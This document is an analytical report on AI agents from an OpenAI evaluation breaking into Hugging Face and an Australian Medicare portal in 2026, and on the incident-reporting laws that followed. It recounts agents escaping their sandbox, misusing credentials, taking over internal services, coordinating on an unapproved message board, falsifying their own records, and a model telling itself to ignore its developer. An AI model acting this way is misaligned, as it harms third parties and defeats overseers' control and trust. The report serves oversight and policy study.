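| Date | OpenAI's management | OpenAI's board | Hugging Face | Authorities | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July: attack | Unaware of it | No evidence that it knew | Detects and stops the intruder around this time | No evidence that they knew | Unaware |
| 16 July: Hugging Face's announcement | Learns of the breach; asks the next day whether OpenAI's data are affected | No evidence that it knew of OpenAI's role | Knows that AI agents broke in, but apparently not whose | FBI knows of the breach by 20 July at the latest | Learns of the breach |
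| 20 July: OpenAI's discovery | Learns that its agents were probably responsible | Date of first notice unpublished | Learns this from OpenAI | US government contact begins around now, according to one source | Unaware of OpenAI's role |
| 21 July: OpenAI's statement | Has preliminary findings | Altman knows; the safety committee receives briefings on new controls | Is investigating with OpenAI | Police and other agencies hear from OpenAI, on unpublished dates | Learns of OpenAI's role, but not of the earlier warnings |
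| 26 August: two reports | Has reconstructed the attack; is still reviewing its own response | Committee oversees the investigation; dates unpublished | Has published its own account | Can read both reports | Learns that staff saw signs in late May |

Before 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported these, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) includes this exchange in a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

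If OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether any of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's logs, the companies might have linked the attack to OpenAI three days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still active inside OpenAI and took control of one of its research clusters on 19 July.

OpenAI went public quickly, the day after it made the connection. Its statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. It did not mention the warnings of May and June or the compromise of 5 July. Whoever drafted it may not have known about the May observations, but the company had opened a formal security incident on 5 July. OpenAI also wrote that the agents were looking for test solutions, whereas METR and Redwood later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer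 worked. That error is easier to excuse than the omissions because the account was preliminary.

On 28 July OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it disclosed that agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to the internal package service on 19 July. The statements are consistent, because those agents did not attack Hugging Face. But a director deciding whether Astra was safe to release would have needed to know about the 19 July access.

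Less is known about what the authorities were told. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its role only after someone had alerted the FBI. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. One of Bloomberg's sources said contact with the US government began when OpenAI learned of the breach. OpenAI also notified the European Union, while California officials said state law did not require a report. There is no evidence that any authority heard about the events of 5 July in time to question the restart two days later.

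### When the board was told

OpenAI has not published the date its directors first heard of the breach. Altman, who is a director, wrote about it on X on 21 July, as Common Dreams reported, so at least one of them knew by then. In a statement that day, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on new infrastructure controls and their effects. The committee had probably heard something by 21 July, then, but a briefing on new controls may not have included the earlier warnings. On 28 July OpenAI said it would go through the incident with the committee after completing its review.

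The August report is more specific about management than about the board. OpenAI wrote that teams across the company reported regularly to executives during the response. It also wrote that its investigation and repairs were subject to its usual safety governance, including oversight by the committee, but it gave no dates for the committee's meetings.

Directors could have done more with a notice on 5 July than with one on 21 July. Under a 24-hour reporting rule like Boeing's, OpenAI's directors would have known by 6 July that AI agents had taken over an internal service. The committee could have asked whether anyone had seen such behaviour before, and pressed management not to resume the tests until someone had tried to get around the fixes. But management would first have had to recognise the takeover as a significant safety incident, and OpenAI admits it did not yet understand the wider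 implications.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules on escalation. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts from its automated monitoring, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Its description of the new rules includes no deadline for telling the board.

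### Two investigations of the same attack

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for an analysis and limited the period it covered. The two organisations published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | OpenAI | OpenAI; the investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access |
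| Who investigated | OpenAI staff, with lawyers and outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike | Two METR researchers, and one from Redwood working under contract to METR |
| Time | From 19 July to 26 August | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits, plus drafting elsewhere |
| Records | OpenAI's own systems | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, all supplied by OpenAI |
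| Staff | Teams across the company | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth |
| Main subject | The attack, the events before it, and repairs | The agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Left unresolved | Why the early warnings did not lead to a stronger response | Whether agents had altered some records, and everything outside the agreed scope |

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. As a result, no independent investigator has examined why staff let the tests continue after the warnings, which is probably what a board would most want to know. OpenAI was still looking into that itself in August.

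OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much weaker report. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the second visit. They then calculated that these covered a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, which brought the share to just over 90%. The investigators learned only at that point that agents had falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

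The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but could not rule it out. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. But they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

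METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it worked as an adviser to OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement because it can keep an expert's work confidential if somebody sues.

In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, urged OpenAI to publish the agents' records so that all researchers could study them. METR and Redwood saw the records, but the public got only the excerpts in their report.

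### What OpenAI's review changed

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The three organizations exchanged drafts for most of August. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR and Redwood say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report points out, and they stood by their findings.

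The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some figures, including details of transcript length. The visible cuts make it harder for outsiders to check the interpretation, but they leave the main numbers intact.

Readers cannot tell how much the changes in emphasis and tone softened the report, because they have not seen the drafts. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Several of the findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so I am less worried about how this pressure affected them than that it could affect a report on a less cooperative company.

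### OpenAI's disclosure process

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting them, according to Asianet Newsable, which relays an Axios report. The earliest dated from the previous October. In 27 of its own working summaries, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developer's messages. Another invented earnings data after failing to find the real figures. During training, models also used OpenAI's internal package service as a message board, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

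Any employee can now flag a suspected incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. Each case then goes onto one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI publishes the incident within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI publishes it within twelve business days.
- **Larger investigation:** OpenAI may take longer, particularly if the case involves other organisations.

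It is unclear whether the reviewing teams also choose the track or who settles disagreements about it, but no outsider appears to have a say.

The targets give employees a date by which to expect publication, and grounds to complain if that date passes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has missed a target, because they do not know when an employee flagged the incident. OpenAI can also move a case to the slowest track or abandon the process, since no law requires it. Cases that harm other companies are among those most likely to take longest, even though those companies need the information most urgently.

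If the team that noticed the forbidden internet access had flagged it on 26 May, OpenAI would have published the incident by about 11 June on the twelve-day track, a month before the attack. But agents had also used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials on 26 May, and reviewers who discovered this could have justified a longer investigation. The targets would have made no difference to the announcement of the July breach, which OpenAI published one day after connecting the breach to its agents. Most of the delay came earlier, while staff did not recognise what they were seeing.

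### GovAI's recommendations applied to the breach

Two days after OpenAI announced its process, the research organisation GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations on how the law should handle such events.

Kara would extend compulsory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these changes could have alerted a regulator before the attack. The activity in May took place during training, and agents took over the package service during an evaluation. A law that covered only released models, or only serious harm, would probably have missed both. The deadline would matter too. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI's report on the takeover it found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A report on the activity of 26 May would have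 been due on 10 June.

A more reliable way to trace agents to their developers might have let Hugging Face call OpenAI during the attack, instead of hearing from OpenAI a week later. A label on the agents' traffic might not have been enough, because the agents worked partly through other people's accounts. Developers could also keep searchable records of their agents' activity and check them when a victim asks.

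Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In this case an investigation would have produced better information, but not sooner, unless it had begun after the takeover of 5 July. An investigator with legal powers could have examined the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

Rules on which data developers must preserve would have made any investigation more reliable. OpenAI kept the storage of the service it took offline on 5 July, but the transcripts it gave METR and Redwood lacked times for individual actions, and most were missing small parts. The investigators had to reconstruct the times. A copy of the message board stored where the agents could not access it would also have shown whether the agents had altered the original.

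Kara proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. It probably would not have brought the first announcement forward, since OpenAI published soon after learning of its role. It might have led to a fuller statement on 21 July, because a company that fears a lawsuit like the California attorney general's has a reason not to volunteer the signs it missed.

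Finally, Kara would require developers to plan repairs, have someone check that the repairs are made, and share the lessons with the industry. OpenAI's repairs of early July failed almost at once, so someone would have had to test them before the restart, and a check some months later would have been useless. Sharing lessons could have helped both OpenAI and other companies, because other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

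### Objections to near-miss reports and independent investigations

The Frontier Model Forum's warning that trivial reports can hide serious ones also applies to near misses. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem in training, and most of it is simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. Legislators could require near-miss reports only when an agent gains internet access or administrator control without permission. That would have covered the events of May, June and early July but not ordinary cheating.

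Near-miss reports can also help attackers. A public notice on 5 July might have revealed a software flaw before the maker could fix it, while other companies were still using the software. A confidential report to a regulator would carry less risk. A company could avoid reporting near misses by not looking for them, so the reporting duty would also need to include a minimum standard of monitoring. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but they were not running on these tests.

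The main objection to independent investigation is that investigators could take trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about this with outside evaluators, and that what they consider secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. OpenAI nevertheless gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and protected its secrets by controlling what they published. A law could keep that access but let someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

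Investigations also take time from staff who are still trying to contain an incident. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR suggests that narrower initial investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. But stopping after an initial investigation is risky. The investigators left their first visit to OpenAI with too few transcripts to draw confident conclusions.

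Companies might also be less helpful if they were legally required to admit investigators. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood back twice and gave them more data than it had planned, which a company might not do for investigators it had been forced to admit. But a company that had handled an incident badly could decline to invite anyone, and investigators would then get access only if the law required it.

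## OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched the records of its earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August 2026 it had found that one of its agents had broken into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The break-in had happened in June, and the agency had not noticed it. OpenAI reported it in September by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public.

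### What the agent reached

The agent was researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline drawn from government emails and text messages, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes health statistics. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. It found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password.

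The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the information the agent obtained consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal details.

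On 18 September, officials told the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, that there was no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or of ongoing access. This was the government's first assurance about personal data, and it used almost the same words as OpenAI's email. Services Australia was still checking its logs that day to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

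OpenAI's models had also visited the websites of the Institute, Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called these visits "entirely normal" because the agent got only public information. However, the agent had tried to get more from the Institute.

Albanese promised that investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has not published their findings. The portal was an old system separate from the main Medicare network, and an intruder who needs no password cannot trigger an alert for stolen passwords. But Albanese also said that the portal had blocked the agent before it found a way around, so monitoring might have detected the blocked attempts.

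### Eighty-three days

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) recounts the Guardian's report that OpenAI told the government in mid-September, but Albanese gave the date as 10 September. Documents that Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November support Albanese's date. Mid-September is roughly when the news spread beyond Services Australia.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
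|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 am | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline | 88 |
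| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers, and the AI Safety Institute, learn of the intrusion | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it from New York | 97 |

OpenAI therefore notified the government 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after discovering it. It could not have reported the intrusion during the first 54 days, because poor monitoring had left it unaware. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew that a government server would execute instructions from strangers, while Services Australia, which could have switched the server off, did not know. The agency took the portal offline within hours of its staff confirming the flaw.

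OpenAI might have needed some of those 29 days to work out what its agent had done, because its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It could still have sent a short warning about the flaw and explained the rest later. Marles met Altman in California in early September, about a week before the email, but there is no public evidence that Altman knew of the intrusion by then.

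The choice of inbox added a day and a half to the delay. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes a generic address that staff checked only once a day. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. An outside researcher would report a flaw the same way, so the message probably looked routine in an inbox full of such reports. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, complained that OpenAI's report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place.

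The government then took nine days to pass the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low" and focused on confirming and fixing the flaw. When one of Gallagher's staff asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of cybersecurity, Garrett McDonald, replied that it had not. The staff member suggested telling the Institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

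### OpenAI's explanation and apology

OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". It wrote in an apology published on 29 September, "We also should have handled our response better." At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the agents' access to government websites.

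Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. A common rule would at least specify whom companies must tell and by when, though OpenAI did not need one to report this intrusion in August.

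### Whether any law required notice

Australia had no law that clearly obliged OpenAI to tell the government. It does require operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as a minister explained in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But that duty falls on whoever runs the system under attack, so it does little good if the operator has not noticed the attack and only the developer's staff know about it.

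Australia's general data-breach law has the same limitation. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. Services Australia, not OpenAI, held the data on the portal, and the agent apparently took no personal information. An agent could enter a government server and alter its files without triggering this duty, as long as it did not access personal data.

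It is less certain that OpenAI broke no law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent acted "without breaking any current law", and government sources told the broadcaster ABC in September that OpenAI was unlikely to have broken the law, but no court has considered the question. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Services Australia, as the victim, could have reported one.

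A prosecution could still be difficult because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agent to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to remove this defence, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

### The Rapid Review

Albanese's government commissioned a Rapid Review in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not the report itself. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The prime minister's department led the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which therefore helped review its own response. Marles said the report showed that Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good", but the public cannot check his statement against the report.

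The government accepted every recommendation, but the main ones are only for officials to consider or explore changes. As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, they create no reporting rule and set no start date. Some headlines overstated the recommendations by announcing that Australia would impose criminal penalties.

The government will clarify when its own agencies must report vulnerabilities and incidents, and to whom. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* connects this to the four days that Services Australia took to inform the Signals Directorate after reading the email. Clearer rules would shorten such delays, but they apply only once an agency knows about an incident. Burke also wants the government to use AI to find flaws in its systems before attackers do. He said the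 time between when a flaw is detected and when it is exploited had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

Recommendation 3 is that the government consider requiring reports, by a deadline, on AI safety matters that include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This breadth is important because a duty to report only serious harm might not have covered the Medicare intrusion, which Australian officials considered minor. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

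Recommendation 4 would protect those who report incidents and near misses promptly. When a company volunteers information about an incident, Australia's existing "limited use" protections restrict how authorities can use it in enforcement action against the company. The review suggests exploring similar protections for AI developers.

Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company could commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

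The threat of prosecution could make developers slower to report, so the protections need to be clear. But if authorities cannot use a company's report against it, they may struggle to prove a case when the victim noticed nothing. In the Medicare case, the agency could use its logs to show what the agent did on the server, but the evidence of what OpenAI had done to prevent it was in California.

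### The proposed law

On the day it released the recommendations, the government also announced that it would legislate binding rules for frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed obligations. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
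- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. None of this is law yet, but Albanese expects parliament to legislate early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* transcript.

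Piper Alderman finds most of the important terms undefined. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, or whether the test will be computing power, capability or revenue. It has not defined an incident or a serious risk, or said how fast "rapidly" is. It also has not specified the size of the penalties or whether directors could face them personally. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June intrusion would have broken the proposed rules.

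The parliamentary inquiry's final report makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says that the committee wants clear reporting deadlines and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Under the committee's version of limited use, regulators could not base penalties on information that companies had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. They could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence.

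The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

### A government that is both victim and regulator

As a victim, the Australian government needed OpenAI to explain the flaw, hand over its evidence and keep quiet until the portal was safe. On 18 September, government staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, because the company had just announced its deadlines for disclosing incidents. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to disclose the breach without the agency's consent. That was sensible during the repair, but a regulator that negotiates with a company over publicity may find it awkward to criticise the company for secrecy.

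The government also had to explain its own delays. The public knows the details because Senator Fatima Payman requested the emails and text messages, and Gallagher had to answer to parliament. An investigator independent of both the developer and the affected agency would have less reason to protect either.

OpenAI's operations in the United States were harder to investigate. Australian officials could inspect their own server, but they could not see what instructions the agent had received, why it had unrestricted internet access, or how many other runs had ended in the same way. They had no power to search OpenAI's records in San Francisco. The Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team and helped arrange a call for the following week with security staff in San Francisco.

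The proposed law would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. This would give the government some influence over OpenAI, which has Australian customers and is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney. However, the agent was not serving an Australian customer when it entered the portal. A developer with no business in Australia could run a similar test and reach a similar server without fear of losing access to the market.

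The parliamentary committee suggests that developers who train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. An institute in the developer's country could examine systems that Australian officials cannot reach. But Australia would then depend on that institute's access and its willingness to share what it found, so the law would need to specify which evidence must reach the Australian regulator.

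## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a reporting law like the one Australia is planning, but state officials decided that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. New York and Illinois have passed laws that largely follow California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. Both set shorter deadlines, and Illinois will also make large developers hire independent auditors.

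### What California requires

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies as soon as they start a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very capable model without publishing a safety framework. It would still have to report incidents, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so, because the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

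A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does in response. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons. The law lets the company decide what its rules say. For instance, the company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it does not have to hire any.

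Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Using a model inside the company does not count as a release, nor does giving it to outsiders mainly for testing.

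Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer sends it to the office in writing. SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so two companies with similar models could send very different amounts of detail.

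Developers send incident reports to the same agency, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Members of the public can also use the portal, so a victim such as Hugging Face could report an attack itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The law does not require it to identify the victims, list the surviving records or describe the repair.

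Californians cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through a public-records request. Within the state's Office of Emergency Services, only staff who need to see the summaries may have access to them. The office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the office must also publish an annual report that combines the details of incidents and omits company names. If that report contains no incidents, legislators will not know whether nothing serious happened or whether serious events fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

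### The definition of a critical safety incident

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law defines four kinds of incident. Two of them refer to catastrophic risk, which has the same meaning as in the law's whistleblower rules: a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

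| Kind of incident | Key words of the law | The July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | No known death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An unsupervised cyberattack, which is the right type of event, but with no known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but there was no known death or injury |
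| Deception | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Arguable |

The deception clause is the only one that does not depend on harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that this clause therefore determines whether a developer must report an event before anyone is hurt. It applies only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it does not cover deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

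Some of what OpenAI's agents did looks deceptive, such as exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved and falsifying small parts of their own records. They also broke into a server through a software flaw, which is harder to call deception because they overcame a control without necessarily misleading anyone. The clause might not cover an agent that escaped by force and made no attempt to hide it.

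KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running at the time. The law's wording is narrower, excluding evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well models exploit software flaws. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with safeguards switched off naturally encourages a model to get around controls, but the test was not designed to find out whether agents would falsify their records.

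Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, because SB 53 gives no way to measure it. About 700 agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". But the agents were mostly trying to find out how a scoring system worked, and they ran without safeguards that customers' models normally have.

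### California's decision

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. The parts of the definition that require death, injury or catastrophe did not apply, but neither official's published remarks address the part about deception.

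METR and Redwood published the best evidence of deception, their findings about the falsified records, on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke at the hearing. If those findings brought the breach within the deception clause, OpenAI's 15 days would have started when it discovered the falsification, not the attack. Nobody has reported that the office reconsidered its decision.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Incident reports are confidential, so she could not tell from the lack of public reports whether companies were complying. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover other incidents disclosed later either, including intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models and the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI's agents in May.

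California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that his office announced an investigation in September and sued in San Francisco on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. The suit also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

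Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. CBS News reported that he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI said it had worked constructively with his office and shared information. The lawsuit may force the company to produce its records, but it began four months after the attack, and even a large penalty would not give the state the early notice that an incident report is supposed to provide.

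### Should the definition be wider?

The best reason for a narrow definition is that a disaster agency has to be able to act on the reports it gets. Companies deal with attempted intrusions all the time, and most have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Death and injury are also easier to recognise than "increased risk", which people can dispute. The exclusion for deception that a test was meant to provoke makes sense, because developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report every instance.

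The definition was also a political compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. The law might have failed if its definition had covered every near miss. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed bill would have covered the July breach.

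Waiting for harm is a particularly bad rule when the developer cannot see the harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of stolen weights. The developer can detect the theft but may never learn what the thief does with the model. The paper argues for reporting before confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. Under SB 53's reporting rules, a developer that discovered the theft of its most dangerous model would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt. (The law's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which also counts theft that causes property damage.)

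Requiring a report of stolen model weights only after someone has been injured is hard to reconcile with the California legislature's reasons for SB 53. The law's findings describe prompt reports as essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". Once someone has been injured, it is too late for the authorities to warn likely targets or help recover the weights.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the takeover of OpenAI's internal software service on 5 July, because no other organisation's security was involved. OpenAI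 separately proposed stronger protection against models that get around internal controls. The quoted proposal covers only monitoring, so legislators would still have to specify when a developer must send a report.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Nobody has a duty to review the definition of an incident. The legislature could still make theft of model weights and unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems reportable even if nobody has been hurt.

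### The Midas Project's complaint

Outsiders can check some of SB 53's other requirements by reading what companies publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this in September 2026 and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the complaint.

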